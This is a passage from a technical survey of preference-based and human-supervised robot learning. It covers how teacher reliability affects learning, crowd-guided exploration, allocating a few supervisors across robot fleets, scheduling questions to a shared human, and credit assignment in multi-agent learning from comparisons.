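A less rational teacher can be more useful when the learner needs to find out how much better one option is. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to $\Delta = 1$ and $\Delta = 3$, so that A is better in either case. A teacher with $\beta=4$ chooses A at least 98% of the time for both values, so the answer provides only 0.009 bits of information about $\Delta$. A teacher with $\beta=1$ chooses A 73% of the time if $\Delta$ is 1 and 95% if it is 3, which provides 0.072 bits, about eight times as much. The more rational teacher is more useful when the learner doesn't yet know which option is better. If $\Delta$ is equally likely to be 1 or $-1$, an answer provides 0.87 bits with $\beta=4$ and 0.16 bits with $\beta=1$.

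Barnett and colleagues tested the rule with 21 simulated teachers, whose $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 4, on a toy problem of recommending restaurants. The reward had three weights, and each run had 100 randomly chosen questions. Over 100 runs, the rule learned the weights more accurately than always asking the most rational teacher or asking teachers at random. It tended to ask the most rational teachers first and less rational ones later.

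The benefit of less rational teachers depends on the kind of mistakes they make. The formula assumes that people are wrong more often when the options are close in value. If someone presses the wrong button 20% of the time regardless of the options, their mistakes reveal nothing about how far apart the values are. The method also assumes that every teacher has the same reward, and Barnett and colleagues leave differences in taste for future work.

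A learner usually has to estimate its trainers' reliability as it learns. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combines such estimates with a method for choosing which questions to ask. Trainers judge whether single actions are right or wrong, and the learner also receives an ordinary reward from the environment. After each attempt, the learner asks about the actions whose quality is most uncertain.

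The experiments used four simulated trainers, who were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. One task was to control insulin doses in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The table shows the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range during training, averaged over five runs.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
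| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Getting feedback helped more than choosing which questions to ask, but choosing them still added 5 to 8 percentage points. On small grid maps, choosing questions made little difference when many routes led to the goal. It helped more when the agent had to pass through particular gates, presumably because one wrong move there mattered more.

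Estimating a trainer's reliability protected the learner when the trainer was worse than expected, though knowing the true reliability worked better. A trainer who is correct only 30% of the time is useful because the learner can reverse the answers. As with negative weights in *Crowd-PrefRL*, reversing them would be a mistake if the trainer wanted something else. The tests included trainers who made errors but none who wanted different things, because all the simulated trainers judged actions against the same expert policy. The learner also stored a separate value for every state and action, which is impractical for a robot arm with continuous movements.

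### Using a crowd only to guide exploration

Another way to limit the damage from wrong answers is to avoid using people's answers as a reward. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduced Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), in which a crowd influences where a robot explores, while the robot learns how to act from its own experience.

People see two states and choose the one closer to a given goal, such as an open kitchen cabinet. A network trained on their answers with the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a distance $d(s)$ from each state $s$ to the goal. The robot then picks a state it has already reached, with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha d(s)}$, returns to it and explores at random. For states at distances of 1, 2 and 3 with $\alpha=1$, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the robot still sometimes visits states that people have wrongly ranked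 as distant.

To learn how to act, the robot treats every state it reaches as if it had been the goal. If it tries to open the cabinet but ends up at the microwave, that attempt becomes an example of how to reach the microwave. This step doesn't use human answers, so wrong answers can slow the robot down but don't change what counts as success.

Answers can also arrive late, because the robot keeps exploring while it waits. This would suit someone supervising several robots. According to MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, people took less than two minutes to give 30 labels, or under 4 seconds each. The project page for *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* reports that HuGE needed half as many labels on average as an earlier method in which people selected the states to explore from.

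The crowd consisted of 109 people in 13 countries without special training. MIT News links them to the tests on real robot arms, which learned to draw the letter U and to pick up and place objects. But the paper and its project page describe the crowd experiment as a simulated kitchen task, and the paper attributes the real-robot feedback to occasional answers from human supervisors. The tests on real arms therefore show that the method works on hardware, but they are uncertain evidence that a large untrained crowd can teach a physical robot.

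HuGE tolerates errors in answers about how to reach a goal, but someone still has to choose the goal. Answers about which state is closer to the goal also don't show how the robot's owner would like it to move.

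## Dividing few supervisors among many robots

When several robots need help at once, the system needs a rule for choosing which of them gets the next free supervisor. Researchers have studied this choice mostly for robots that run into trouble while they work. In those systems, supervisors take control of a robot, steer it out of trouble and hand control back, rather than answer comparisons. The same problem arises when many learners wait for one person's labels, and some of the solutions also apply there.

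### The fleet problem

By 2022, Amazon, Waymo and Zoox were using remote staff to help robots that got stuck. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, turned this arrangement into a formal problem, which they call interactive fleet learning. A fleet of $N$ robots shares one policy, and $M$ supervisors look after it, with $M$ much smaller than $N$. At each timestep, an allocation rule fills in a table with a row for each robot and a column for each supervisor:

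$$\alpha_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}\le 1,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_{ij}\le 1$$

If $\alpha_{ij}=1$, supervisor $j$ is helping robot $i$. The two sums ensure that no robot has two supervisors and no supervisor has two robots.

If the robot can still move, the supervisor chooses its actions by remote control (teleoperation). Those actions join a dataset that the shared policy learns to imitate, so the other robots also learn from the help given to one. If the robot has fallen over or dropped its object, it sits idle until someone physically fixes the problem. This hard reset adds nothing to the dataset.

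Hoque and colleagues judge an allocation rule by its return on human effort (ROHE), the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1+\text{total time supervisors spend helping}}$$

In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and human time is measured in hundreds of timesteps. Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 1,000 tasks and use 50,000 timesteps of help. The ROHE is $0.1\times1000/501\approx0.2$. With half as much help for the same tasks, it would be about 0.4.

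The ratio can mislead when reported alone. A fleet that completes only 10 tasks without any help scores 1.0, five times the busy fleet's score. The score also rises with $M$ even when total labour stays the same, so splitting those 50,000 timesteps among 20 supervisors would raise the busy fleet's score from 0.2 to 0.4.

### Which robot comes first

Fleet-DAgger is a family of allocation rules. Each rule gives every robot a priority score at every timestep, and a free supervisor goes to the highest-scoring robot that has no supervisor. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if supervisors are free, which saves human time. A supervisor who takes control of a robot stays with it for a minimum period to avoid switching constantly between robots.

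The scores draw on these signals:

- Constraint violation: the robot has failed and needs a hard reset.
- Uncertainty: ensemble disagreement, measured on proposed actions instead of predicted rewards.
- Risk: another network, trained on recorded failures, estimates the probability that the robot will soon violate a constraint.

C.U.R., the rule that Hoque and colleagues recommend, gives priority to robots that have failed, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk of failing. If one robot lies on the floor, another is uncertain and a third is close to falling, two supervisors go to the first two. At the start of training, however, C.U.R. leaves failed robots idle because the policy is still so poor that a reset robot would soon fail again. Supervisors are more useful teleoperating robots, which produces training data.

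### A hundred simulated robots and four real arms

The simulations had 100 robots and only 10 supervisors, so it mattered which robots received supervision. The supervisors were programs running policies already trained by reinforcement learning. The fleets were two-legged humanoids that had to walk, four-legged ANYmal robots that had to walk, or four-fingered hands that had to manipulate a cube. Each run lasted 10,000 timesteps. A hard reset took 5 timesteps, and a takeover took at least 5.

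C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other rules in all three environments and had a higher return on human effort. The paper reports a return up to 8.8 times higher than the baselines'. On the hand task, the margin was smaller and C.U.R. needed more hard resets than the alternatives, apparently because each reset gave a robot that was still unskilled another chance to drop the cube.

An experiment in the appendix gives a less favourable picture of what the robots learned. After training, the researchers ran each policy for another 10,000 timesteps with supervisors who only performed resets. The table shows the average number of completed tasks over three runs.

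| Environment | No teleoperation during training | Random allocation | Uncertainty, then constraint | C.U.R. | Supervisor program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0 | 746 | 618 | 771 | 894 |
| ANYmal | 33 | 207 | 257 | 257 | 293 |
| Hand | 70 | 7,360 | 3,032 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

On the hand task, random allocation produced a better policy than C.U.R. with about the same amount of human time, and on the humanoid task it came close. Part of C.U.R.'s lead during training must therefore have come from rescuing the right robots at the right moment rather than from better training data. Random allocation also beat the uncertainty rule on two of the three tasks, but that comparison did not match human time, so the uncertainty rule may have used less of it.

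They also varied the number of supervisors from 1 to 50. A single supervisor spent the whole run on resets and still fell behind. At 5 timesteps per reset, one person can perform at most 2,000 resets in a run. Humanoids that had learned only from stored demonstrations needed 11,925 with ten supervisors. On the two walking tasks, 25 supervisors did about as well as 50, and 10 gave the highest ROHE. Since the formula gives higher scores for larger $M$, the 25 supervisors must have spent more than 2.5 times as long helping as the 10 did, for a modest gain in completed tasks.

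In a much smaller physical test, two of the researchers supervised four robot arms, each of which had to push a cube to a target, choosing each push from four options. Over three trials of 250 timesteps per rule, C.U.R. did best on every measure, but only by a small margin. With two people for four arms, there was little allocating to do. The researchers also found that a robot's uncertainty is a poor sign that it needs help when the supervisors are human. If pushing the cube up and then left works as well as left and then up, people pick either one, and the robot becomes unsure of the next push even though it needs no help.

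Larger physical fleets now exist, and people still decide many of the takeovers. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator watches all the robots, calls for takeovers and resets the scenes, while a trained teleoperator works only from a remote-control station. A model also predicts which robots need a takeover. Success rates reached 80–95% on four manipulation tasks, and throughput rose to 1.7–4.2 times that of the original policy. The system also separates useful from useless stretches of the robots' own recordings, so the gains don't show how much the division of labour contributed.

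Takeovers can also produce messy training data, because people tend to hesitate or jerk the controls just as they take over. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, includes a method in which operators watch the robots and step in. To avoid those moments, the method trains only on stretches of movement in which the operator supplied every action.

### Supervisors who act differently

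Hoque and colleagues assume that all supervisors would act the same way. But if one supervisor steers left around a box and another steers right, a policy that averages their actions drives straight into the box. In *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023), the robots learn an energy $E(s,a)$ for each action in each state, with low energy for good actions. Left and right can then both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy.

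This change also requires a new measure of uncertainty. Two networks may both have learned that left and right are fine, yet one proposes left and the other right, and their disagreement looks like ignorance. Datta and colleagues therefore compare the networks' whole distributions over actions. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the distributions that follow from the energies $E_1$ and $E_2$, the Jeffreys divergence is

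$$D_J=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_1}\big[E_2(s,a)-E_1(s,a)\big]+\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_2}\big[E_1(s,a)-E_2(s,a)\big]$$

If both networks give left and right a probability of 0.5 each, the divergence is 0 and nobody needs to help. If one network gives left a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the divergence is 3.5 and the robot moves up the queue.

In the physical test, two people again supervised four arms, but now each cube had to go around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person always pushed clockwise and the other anticlockwise. IIFL averaged 36.3 successes per trial, against 7.0 for the earlier fleet method. Its ROHE was 0.71 against 0.13, about 5.5 times as high (the paper's "4.5×" evidently counts only the increase). Energy-based imitation with no teleoperation during the run reached 20.3 successes, so a large part of the improvement came from the kind of policy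 and the rest from interactive help. However, IIFL needs 82 times as much computing time as an ordinary network to choose an action, and 340 times as much to estimate uncertainty.

### Teaching a team one member at a time

One person can't steer three cooperating robots at once. *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) introduces round-robin behaviour cloning, in which the person controls one robot for an episode while its teammates follow the policies they have learned so far. The person then moves on to the next robot. Each robot stores only its own demonstrations and learns to imitate them.

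In four simulated tasks with two or three agents, this method did at least as well as learning from a program that controlled every agent almost perfectly, even though the program's demonstrations were better. Those demonstrations rarely showed a mistake, whereas a person working alongside half-trained teammates has to keep recovering from their mistakes, and the robots learn to recover too. On physical robots with human demonstrations, the method outperformed cloning from whole-team demonstrations by 3.25 times in navigation and 5.9 times in block pushing. Mattson summarizes this as more than three times better than several single-human baselines.

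The teaching time still grows with the team. According to *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original experiments needed 30 to 50 demonstrations per agent, or 90 to 150 for a team of three, and the last improvements required the most demonstrations. Taking turns also ignores how much help each robot needs, so a robot that already does its part well gets as many turns as one that keeps dropping the load.

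### Instructions that steer a whole group

Some work on supervised robot groups uses feedback that is closer to comparisons. In *Meta Preference Learning for Fast User Adaptation in Human-Supervisory Multi-Robot Deployments* (Huang, Luo and Liu, 2021), one person oversees five simulated drones that search an earthquake site. The person can ask to increase, decrease or maintain the drones' spacing, height, speed and distance from obstacles. Asking for more speed is much like preferring a slightly faster flight to the current one. Each instruction applies to all five drones, so the person's work need not grow with their number.

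A neural network predicts which settings the person would want in each situation, for example near a building or over a possible victim. The researchers pre-trained it by meta-learning, as Hejna and Sadigh later did with reward models, so that it could adapt to a new user from a few instructions. About 20 volunteers helped define three styles (aggressive, medium and reserved), from which the researchers generated about 20,000 artificial users. With pre-training, a period of correction lasted 12.6 steps on average instead of 21.9, a reduction of 42.4%. The baseline varied widely, with a spread of 17 steps. The artificial users all belonged to the same three styles as the training data, so the result is little evidence of how well the network would adapt to a user who is aggressive near buildings and cautious everywhere else.

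### Questions over a stream of tasks

A robot can also waste a person's time by asking about work it will never do. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers one robot and one person packing a known sequence of objects. For each object, the robot can do the job itself, ask the person to do it, ask to learn the skill, or ask how the person wants it done. The last question lets the person choose from all the options, such as every possible bin, so it is not a pairwise comparison.

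In one of their settings, the person's effort has a cost of 100 for teaching a skill, 20 for stating a preference and 80 for packing an object, and each job the robot does has a cost of 10. If only one mug is coming down the line, teaching the robot has a total cost of $100+20+10=130$, so it is better for the person to pack the mug at a cost of 80, without teaching the skill or stating a preference. If two mugs are coming, the total is 140 with teaching and 160 with packing by hand, so it is better to teach the robot.

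With many kinds of object, this becomes a facility location problem, a standard logistics problem in which a company chooses where to open warehouses to minimize the combined cost of building and delivery. Here a taught skill is the warehouse, and later objects that need the skill are its customers. The planner, COIL, asks about a preference only if the answer should lower the cost of the whole plan by more than the cost of asking.

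On a simulated grid with these costs, COIL made 4.13 preference requests per sequence, for a total cost of 840. A version that chose questions by information gain made 6.87 requests, for a total of 974. On a real conveyor with a Franka arm, COIL averaged 1.5 requests and a cost of 870 over four runs, compared with 14 requests and 1,075 when the robot asked whenever it was unsure. In a fifth run, the arm failed to learn to pick up a shiny white mug, and COIL handed 19 of the 20 objects to the person. Simulated users set the costs, and COIL has to know the sequence in advance, which may be possible in a factory but usually isn't in a household.

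### When one question delays another

When several learners share a supervisor, answering one also makes the others wait. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this for software agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information, and in each period it can search for it, do other work or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Questions wait in a queue, and an agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer first.

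They prove that no method of scoring each task separately can always pick the right question. In their example, task A costs 4 for every period it stays unfinished, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer alone. Task B costs 1 per period, and its agent has a 10% chance. Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person can resolve it. The table gives the expected total cost, including small fees, for each choice of the first question to answer.

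| Waiting tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **6.100** | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | **7.360** | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. If C is waiting too, it is better to answer B while A's agent searches, because that agent will probably solve the problem itself, leaving the person free for C.

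Their solution is to calculate how much each pair of tasks delays each other. If $V_{ij}$ is the lowest expected cost of two tasks that share a person, and $V_i$ and $V_j$ are their costs with a person each, the price of sharing is

$$\Delta_{ij}=V_{ij}-V_i-V_j$$

Suppose two tasks with delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period can only wait for the supervisor, who is available half the time. The task with the lower penalty goes second and waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2.

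Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that used these prices cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average, while one that ignored them cost 1.24% more. A simple score is therefore usually good enough when there are few tasks. The difference grew as the queue lengthened, reaching 12.1% with 48 tasks. In a small trial with language-model agents, using the prices cut costs by 11.2% when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, though the savings varied widely between runs.

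Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it loses no time while it waits. This fits a robot learning from comparisons rather well, since it can keep practising until the label arrives. However, they assume that every answer is correct and fully resolves the agent's uncertainty, whereas a single label provides very little information about a reward.

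Fleet-DAgger's priorities are the kind of score the proof rules out, because each depends on only one robot. The proof doesn't apply directly to fleets, but the reason behind it might. A robot that is likely to recover by itself could wait while the supervisor helps one that can't.

### One free minute

The same reasoning applies to comparisons if we measure the value of an answer by its information gain. Suppose a supervisor has one free minute, enough to compare one pair of long clips. Three robots are waiting, and answers to their next queries would provide 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 bits.

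If each robot has its own reward model, the first robot should ask, because its question gains 0.5 bits, the most possible in that minute. Suppose instead that the second and third robots share a reward model, and each gains 0.3 bits from the second robot's question. The second robot should then ask, because both robots use the same 0.3 bits of information, for a total gain of 0.6 bits.

A rule for sharing a supervisor can therefore add up the gains of every learner that a label would help, then divide by the time the question takes:

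$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{\sum_i \text{gain of learner } i \text{ from } q}{\text{seconds needed to answer } q}$$

The division matters when clips differ in length. If the third robot had its own model and its questions took only 10 seconds each, the supervisor could answer six in the minute. Those answers would provide 0.6 bits if each were still worth 0.1, but later answers on the same subject tend to add less. Adding up gains also treats every bit as equally useful, even though some bits concern things a robot will never do.

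### What carries over from takeovers to comparisons

A comparison can usually wait with little loss because the robot keeps practising in the meantime, whereas a stuck robot stands idle until someone resets it. If ten arms need a hard reset and each reset takes an assumed 5 minutes, the last arm waits 45 minutes before anyone reaches it, and together the ten lose 225 minutes. If ten learners each have one comparison waiting, a person can answer them all in 50 seconds. The supervisor can also save the questions for the evening, answer them in a batch or split them with a colleague. A long delay still does some harm, because training continues without the answers. Some questions also need an immediate answer, such as whether a car should brake or overtake.

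Rules that put failed robots first therefore do not apply to most comparisons. The zero score still applies, because the supervisor should be free to do something else when another answer would not help any learner much. The minimum stay probably applies too. In Fleet-DAgger, a minimum takeover of 5 timesteps gave a higher ROHE than a minimum of 1 or of 20 or more. A person labeling drawer clips would presumably also do better to finish several before switching to doors, but none of these studies measured how many.

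A takeover supplies an action at every timestep, whereas a comparison provides at most one bit. A takeover also gets the robot out of trouble immediately, which a comparison can't do, but it requires a skilled operator. Someone who has never held the controls can answer a comparison. Comparisons also handle differences between supervisors better in one respect. If one person prefers passing the box on the left and another on the right, their labels cancel out and both routes get the same reward. The robot can then take either route, while a policy that averaged their steering would hit the box.

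None of these experiments divided comparisons among several learners in training. A test of the scoring rule above should compare it with random allocation and turn-taking, because random allocation was hard to beat on two of Fleet-DAgger's three tasks once the robots had to work without teleoperation.

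## Comparisons for robots that work as a team

When robots work as a team, a label on their joint behaviour doesn't show which robots were responsible for it. This is the credit assignment problem, and it affects any team that learns from a shared reward. Comparisons make it harder because each label covers a whole segment of the team's behaviour.

Suppose two arms carry a tray. Let $x_A$ be 1 if arm A holds up its end and 0 if it gets in the way, and define $x_B$ the same way for arm B. The reward model predicts a return of $w_Ax_A+w_Bx_B$. Both arms fail in early clips and succeed in later ones. Supervisors prefer the successful clip 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these labels determine only the sum of the weights, which is 2.20. Weights of 1.10 and 1.10 fit perfectly, but so do 4.20 and $-2.00$, which would reward arm B for getting in the way.

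Pairs in which only arm B's behaviour changes would help, but more labels of the same kind wouldn't. If supervisors 75% of the time prefer a clip in which both arms do their job to one in which only arm A does, $w_B$ must be 1.10, which leaves 1.10 for $w_A$.

### Three questions about the same runs

A supervisor can compare two runs of the whole team, two robots within one run, or what one robot did in two different runs. The table shows the work each takes for five robots and 500 pairs of runs (1,000 runs in total), at 5 seconds per judgement.

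| Question | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Which run was better for the team? | 500 | 0.7 |
| Which of two robots did more in this run? (all ten pairings) | 10,000 | 13.9 |
| Which run was better for this robot? (all five robots) | 2,500 | 3.5 |

The second row is a worst case, since a supervisor could instead compare only a few pairings or rank all five robots at once. A supervisor might also need less than 3.5 hours if they answer all five robot-specific questions about each pair together, because much of the time is spent watching.

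*DPM* combines comparisons of whole runs with comparisons of the agents' individual contributions, and uses a large language model to supply the answers. The two kinds of comparison complement each other. Comparisons between runs can show whether a run was good, but comparisons between agents can't, because raising every agent's predicted reward by the same amount doesn't change the reward model's predictions about which agent contributed more.

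Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* that comparing robots with each other is meaningless or misleading when the robots have different roles. If one arm holds a plate still while another pushes a peg into it, the second arm moves more, but the first may contribute just as much.

### MAGPIE and its separate evaluators

Mu and colleagues' own method, MAGPIE, asks which run was better for a particular agent. Each agent has its own evaluator, who considers how well the agent played its role, worked with the others and served the common goal. The algorithm uses these labels to fit a separate reward model $\hat r_i$ for each agent. Every model takes the full state and the actions of all $n$ agents as input, because whether one arm should lift depends on what the other is doing. The team's reward is the sum:

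$$\hat r(s,A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat r_i(s,A)$$

Here $A$ is the joint action, the list of all the agents' actions. Mu and colleagues call this monotonic aggregation, because the team's reward rises whenever one agent's reward rises and the others stay the same.

Adding the rewards assumes that they use the same scale. If one evaluator prefers run A and another prefers run B, which run has the higher total depends on the size of each robot's predicted gain. The Bradley–Terry formula infers this size from how consistently people answer, so a 73% preference implies a gap of 1. If an evaluator never makes mistakes, a gap of 30 fits the labels slightly better than a gap of 5, and which one the model learns depends on the details of training. One robot's reward could then outweigh another's for reasons unrelated to the task.

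MAGPIE includes a small penalty to reduce conflicts between the agents. If an agent's evaluator prefers run A but the summed reward is 3 for run A and 5 for run B, the training loss increases by 0.02 times the difference, or 0.04. This encourages the models to score what is good for one agent as good for the team.

The rest of the training loop resembles PEBBLE's, except that a standard method called QMIX trains the team on the summed reward. QMIX uses information about the whole team during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations.

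### What the theorems guarantee

Mu and colleagues prove that their approach leads to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can raise the return by changing its own policy alone. Their first theorem concerns an idealised procedure:

1. Start with any joint policy.
2. Pick one agent, try a different policy for it and leave its teammates unchanged.
3. Keep the new policy if the agent's evaluator prefers the resulting run.
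4. Stop when no evaluator prefers any such change.

The proof assumes that an evaluator prefers a change exactly when it raises the team's true return. Every accepted change therefore raises that return, and because the number of policies is finite, the procedure must eventually stop. At that point no single change can raise the return further, so the policies form a Nash equilibrium. The theorem also requires infinitely long segments and an evaluator who can judge every candidate policy, so Mu and colleagues present the procedure as a conceptual framework.

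A second theorem covers the summed reward. If the reward models match the evaluators' preferences perfectly, and no agent's improvement costs its teammates more than the agent gains, then any joint policy that maximises the sum is a Nash equilibrium. Further theorems deal with imperfect reward models. If each model's error is at most $\epsilon_r$ at every step, no agent can gain more than

$$\epsilon=\frac{2n\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

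by changing its policy, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With three agents and the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows a gain of up to 6. That is small if each agent can earn 1 per step, because the team's maximum return is then 300. Four times as many labels would halve the bound.

The evaluators' task is easier in the idealised procedure than in MAGPIE, the practical algorithm. In the procedure, the two runs come from policies that differ for only one agent, so an evaluator only has to judge which team did better. MAGPIE draws its pairs from stored experience, in which every agent may have behaved differently, so the evaluator has to solve much of the credit problem by working out how much of the difference was due to one agent.

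### A poor outcome that no robot can improve alone

A Nash equilibrium can also be a poor result for the team. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor and each keeps to its left or its right. The table shows the team's reward for each pair of choices.

| | Robot 2 keeps left | Robot 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 keeps left** | 2 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

If both robots keep right, they earn 1. If either switches alone, they block each other and earn 0, so both evaluators reject the switch and the idealised procedure stops. Keeping right is therefore an equilibrium, even though the robots would earn 2 if both kept left.

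The order in which the procedure considers the robots can determine the outcome. Suppose robot 1 starts on the left and robot 2 on the right, so they earn nothing. If robot 1 changes first, it moves to the right, and the team earns 1 and stays there. If robot 2 changes first, it moves to the left and the team earns 2.

Maximising the summed reward finds the better outcome if both evaluators also prefer both left to both right, but the second theorem's assumptions don't guarantee that they do. Suppose each robot's reward model assigns 2 to both right, 1 to both left and 0 to a mismatch. These rewards agree with the team's true return about every change by a single robot, as the theorem requires, but their sum is highest for both right. Mu and colleagues mention a stricter condition, which the theorem doesn't require, that the true team reward rises whenever any agent's reward rises. That condition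 would rule out this example.

Even with the right rewards, the training method may have trouble. The paper's convergence proof covers a simplified version of QMIX and assumes that the value of the best joint policy is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent. In the corridor, this would require the two diagonal payoffs to have the same sum as the other two, but the sums are 3 and 0. QMIX itself is more flexible, but it can't represent these payoffs exactly either, because it gives each robot's action a value that doesn't depend on the teammate's current action. Here, left is better for robot 1 only when robot 2 also keeps left.

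A single comparison of both robots choosing left with both choosing right would show which is better. Whole-team comparisons are useful here because they can show two robots changing at once.

Choosing between equilibria is harder when one team member is a person. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Murthy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a person who steers an arm holding a peg while a robot holds a plate with a hole. The person may have a particular meeting point in mind, and the robot has to guess the person's movements before it can produce clips worth comparing. Bhambri and colleagues adapted PEBBLE and two related methods to two-player driving and walking tasks, and the methods worked well only when the human partner had a single plan and the robot knew what it was.

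### Who answered MAGPIE's questions

Scripts supplied all the labels in MAGPIE's experiments. Mu and colleagues wrote a scoring rule for each role, and a script marked the segment with the higher score as preferred. Each round of questions covered 300 pairs per agent, so a team of three needs 900 labels per round. One person would take 75 minutes to provide them at 5 seconds each.

Three of the four tasks came from a standard set of simple simulations. In one, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In another, a stationary speaker told a moving listener which landmark to visit. In the third, two agents each had a target that only the other knew. The fourth task was a simulated phone factory, where three agents set the speed of circuit-board mounting, assembly and testing.

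Over five runs per task, MAGPIE performed about as well as QMIX trained on the true reward. It learned slightly more slowly and ended with a slightly lower return on the landmark-covering task, but it still performed similarly to QMIX when the researchers increased the team from three agents to six. Removing the penalty for conflicts between agents made little difference apart from slight instability late in training.

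MAGPIE also beat two methods that learn from whole-team labels, but this comparison strongly favoured MAGPIE. The other methods received a random team label whenever the scripts for different agents disagreed about a pair. Mu and colleagues meant this to represent a person overwhelmed by information. If three agents' labels were independent and equally likely to go either way, they would disagree on 75% of pairs. But a person could often judge those pairs correctly from the result, such as how many phones the factory finished.

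The scripts also require much of the reward design that MAGPIE was supposed to avoid. The factory's true reward adds points for finished phones and subtracts points for overflowing buffers and energy use. The circuit-board agent's script scores the agent's efficiency and the line's output, then subtracts penalties for overflows, weighted by energy costs. As with SPLC's written rules for navigation, someone had to choose what to score and how much weight to give each part, here separately for each agent.

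A script has some advantages over a hand-written team reward because its author can consider one role at a time and its scores only have to put runs in the right order. But if a script can already score every segment, the team could train on that score directly. The experiments show that MAGPIE can combine separate labels into useful team behaviour, but not whether people can give such labels accurately, which matters most when nobody can write a scoring rule.

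### Learning from whole-team labels

Several methods use only labels for the whole team and infer each agent's share from them. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a cascade of transformers, neural networks that learn how the parts of a sequence depend on one another. The cascade models how events at different times are related and how the agents' behaviour fits together. Zhu and colleagues report substantial improvements on cooperative tasks, and the learned reward closely resembled one written by experts.

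Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, skip the separate reward model. Their method learns $Q(s,A)$, the expected future return of a joint action, and $V(s)$, the value of a state. The reward follows from the difference between them:

$$r(s,A)=Q(s,A)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If an action has a $Q$ of 10 and leads to a state worth 8, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its reward must be $10-7.2=2.8$. Bui and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the labels train $Q$ directly. They build the team's $Q$ as a weighted sum of one value per agent, with weights that depend on the situation. Each agent then learns to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that were good for the team.

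Bui and colleagues found no human-labelled datasets for such teams, so they created artificial ones. They used 1,000 pairs of runs for simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents, and 2,000 pairs for battles in the video game StarCraft II. They used a script to label the run from the better set of recordings as the preferred one, and made a second set of labels for the battles with GPT-4o. The win rates in the table are averages over the 15 battles in the newer version of the StarCraft II benchmark. The last column shows the return for Hopper, the one-legged robot, with script labels.

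| Method | Wins, script labels | Wins, GPT-4o labels | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the preferred runs | 21.6% | 26.3% | 808 |
| Each agent learns separately from the team label | 17.9% | 22.6% | 782 |
| Fit a reward model, then train the team | 22.3% | 27.8% | 890 |
| Add the agents' values with equal weights | 28.8% | 32.3% | 847 |
| O-MAPL | 31.7% | 35.3% | 1,114 |

Applying the team's label to each agent worked worse than imitating the preferred runs. This is the credit problem: an agent that played badly on a winning team is trained as if it had played well. Summing the agents' values fixed most of this in the battles, and O-MAPL's learned weights raised results by about 3 more percentage points. On the other two simulated robots, O-MAPL's lead was smaller than the spread of its results.

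GPT-4o's labels may have worked better because the script ranked runs only by which team produced them, so it would favor the better team's run even when that run was worse. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses language-model labels. Its method produces separate rewards for the team and for each agent, and the paper reports better results than existing methods on the same families of tasks. Neither result shows how many answers a person would have to give.

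### Which runs need labels

How well these methods divide the credit depends on which runs supervisors compare. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) study how varied the runs must be for an algorithm to find a Nash equilibrium from stored comparisons in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their setting, each agent has its own reward and its own label for every pair of runs.

For a single robot, data that cover the best policy can be enough. The algorithm can copy behavior that the data show to be good and give everything else the lowest plausible value. Zhang and colleagues prove that this isn't enough with several agents. Suppose the corridor robots have separate rewards and the data contain only runs in which both keep left. A robot that switched to the right might be blocked and earn nothing, or it might push through and earn more. The data would be the same in both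 cases, so no algorithm could determine whether both keeping left is an equilibrium.

It is enough if the data also cover every unilateral deviation, meaning every change that one agent could make while the others stick to the equilibrium. Let $U_D(\pi)$ be the uncertainty that remains about a joint policy $\pi$ after learning from dataset $D$. The condition is that

$$\max_{i,\,\pi_i}\;U_D(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})$$

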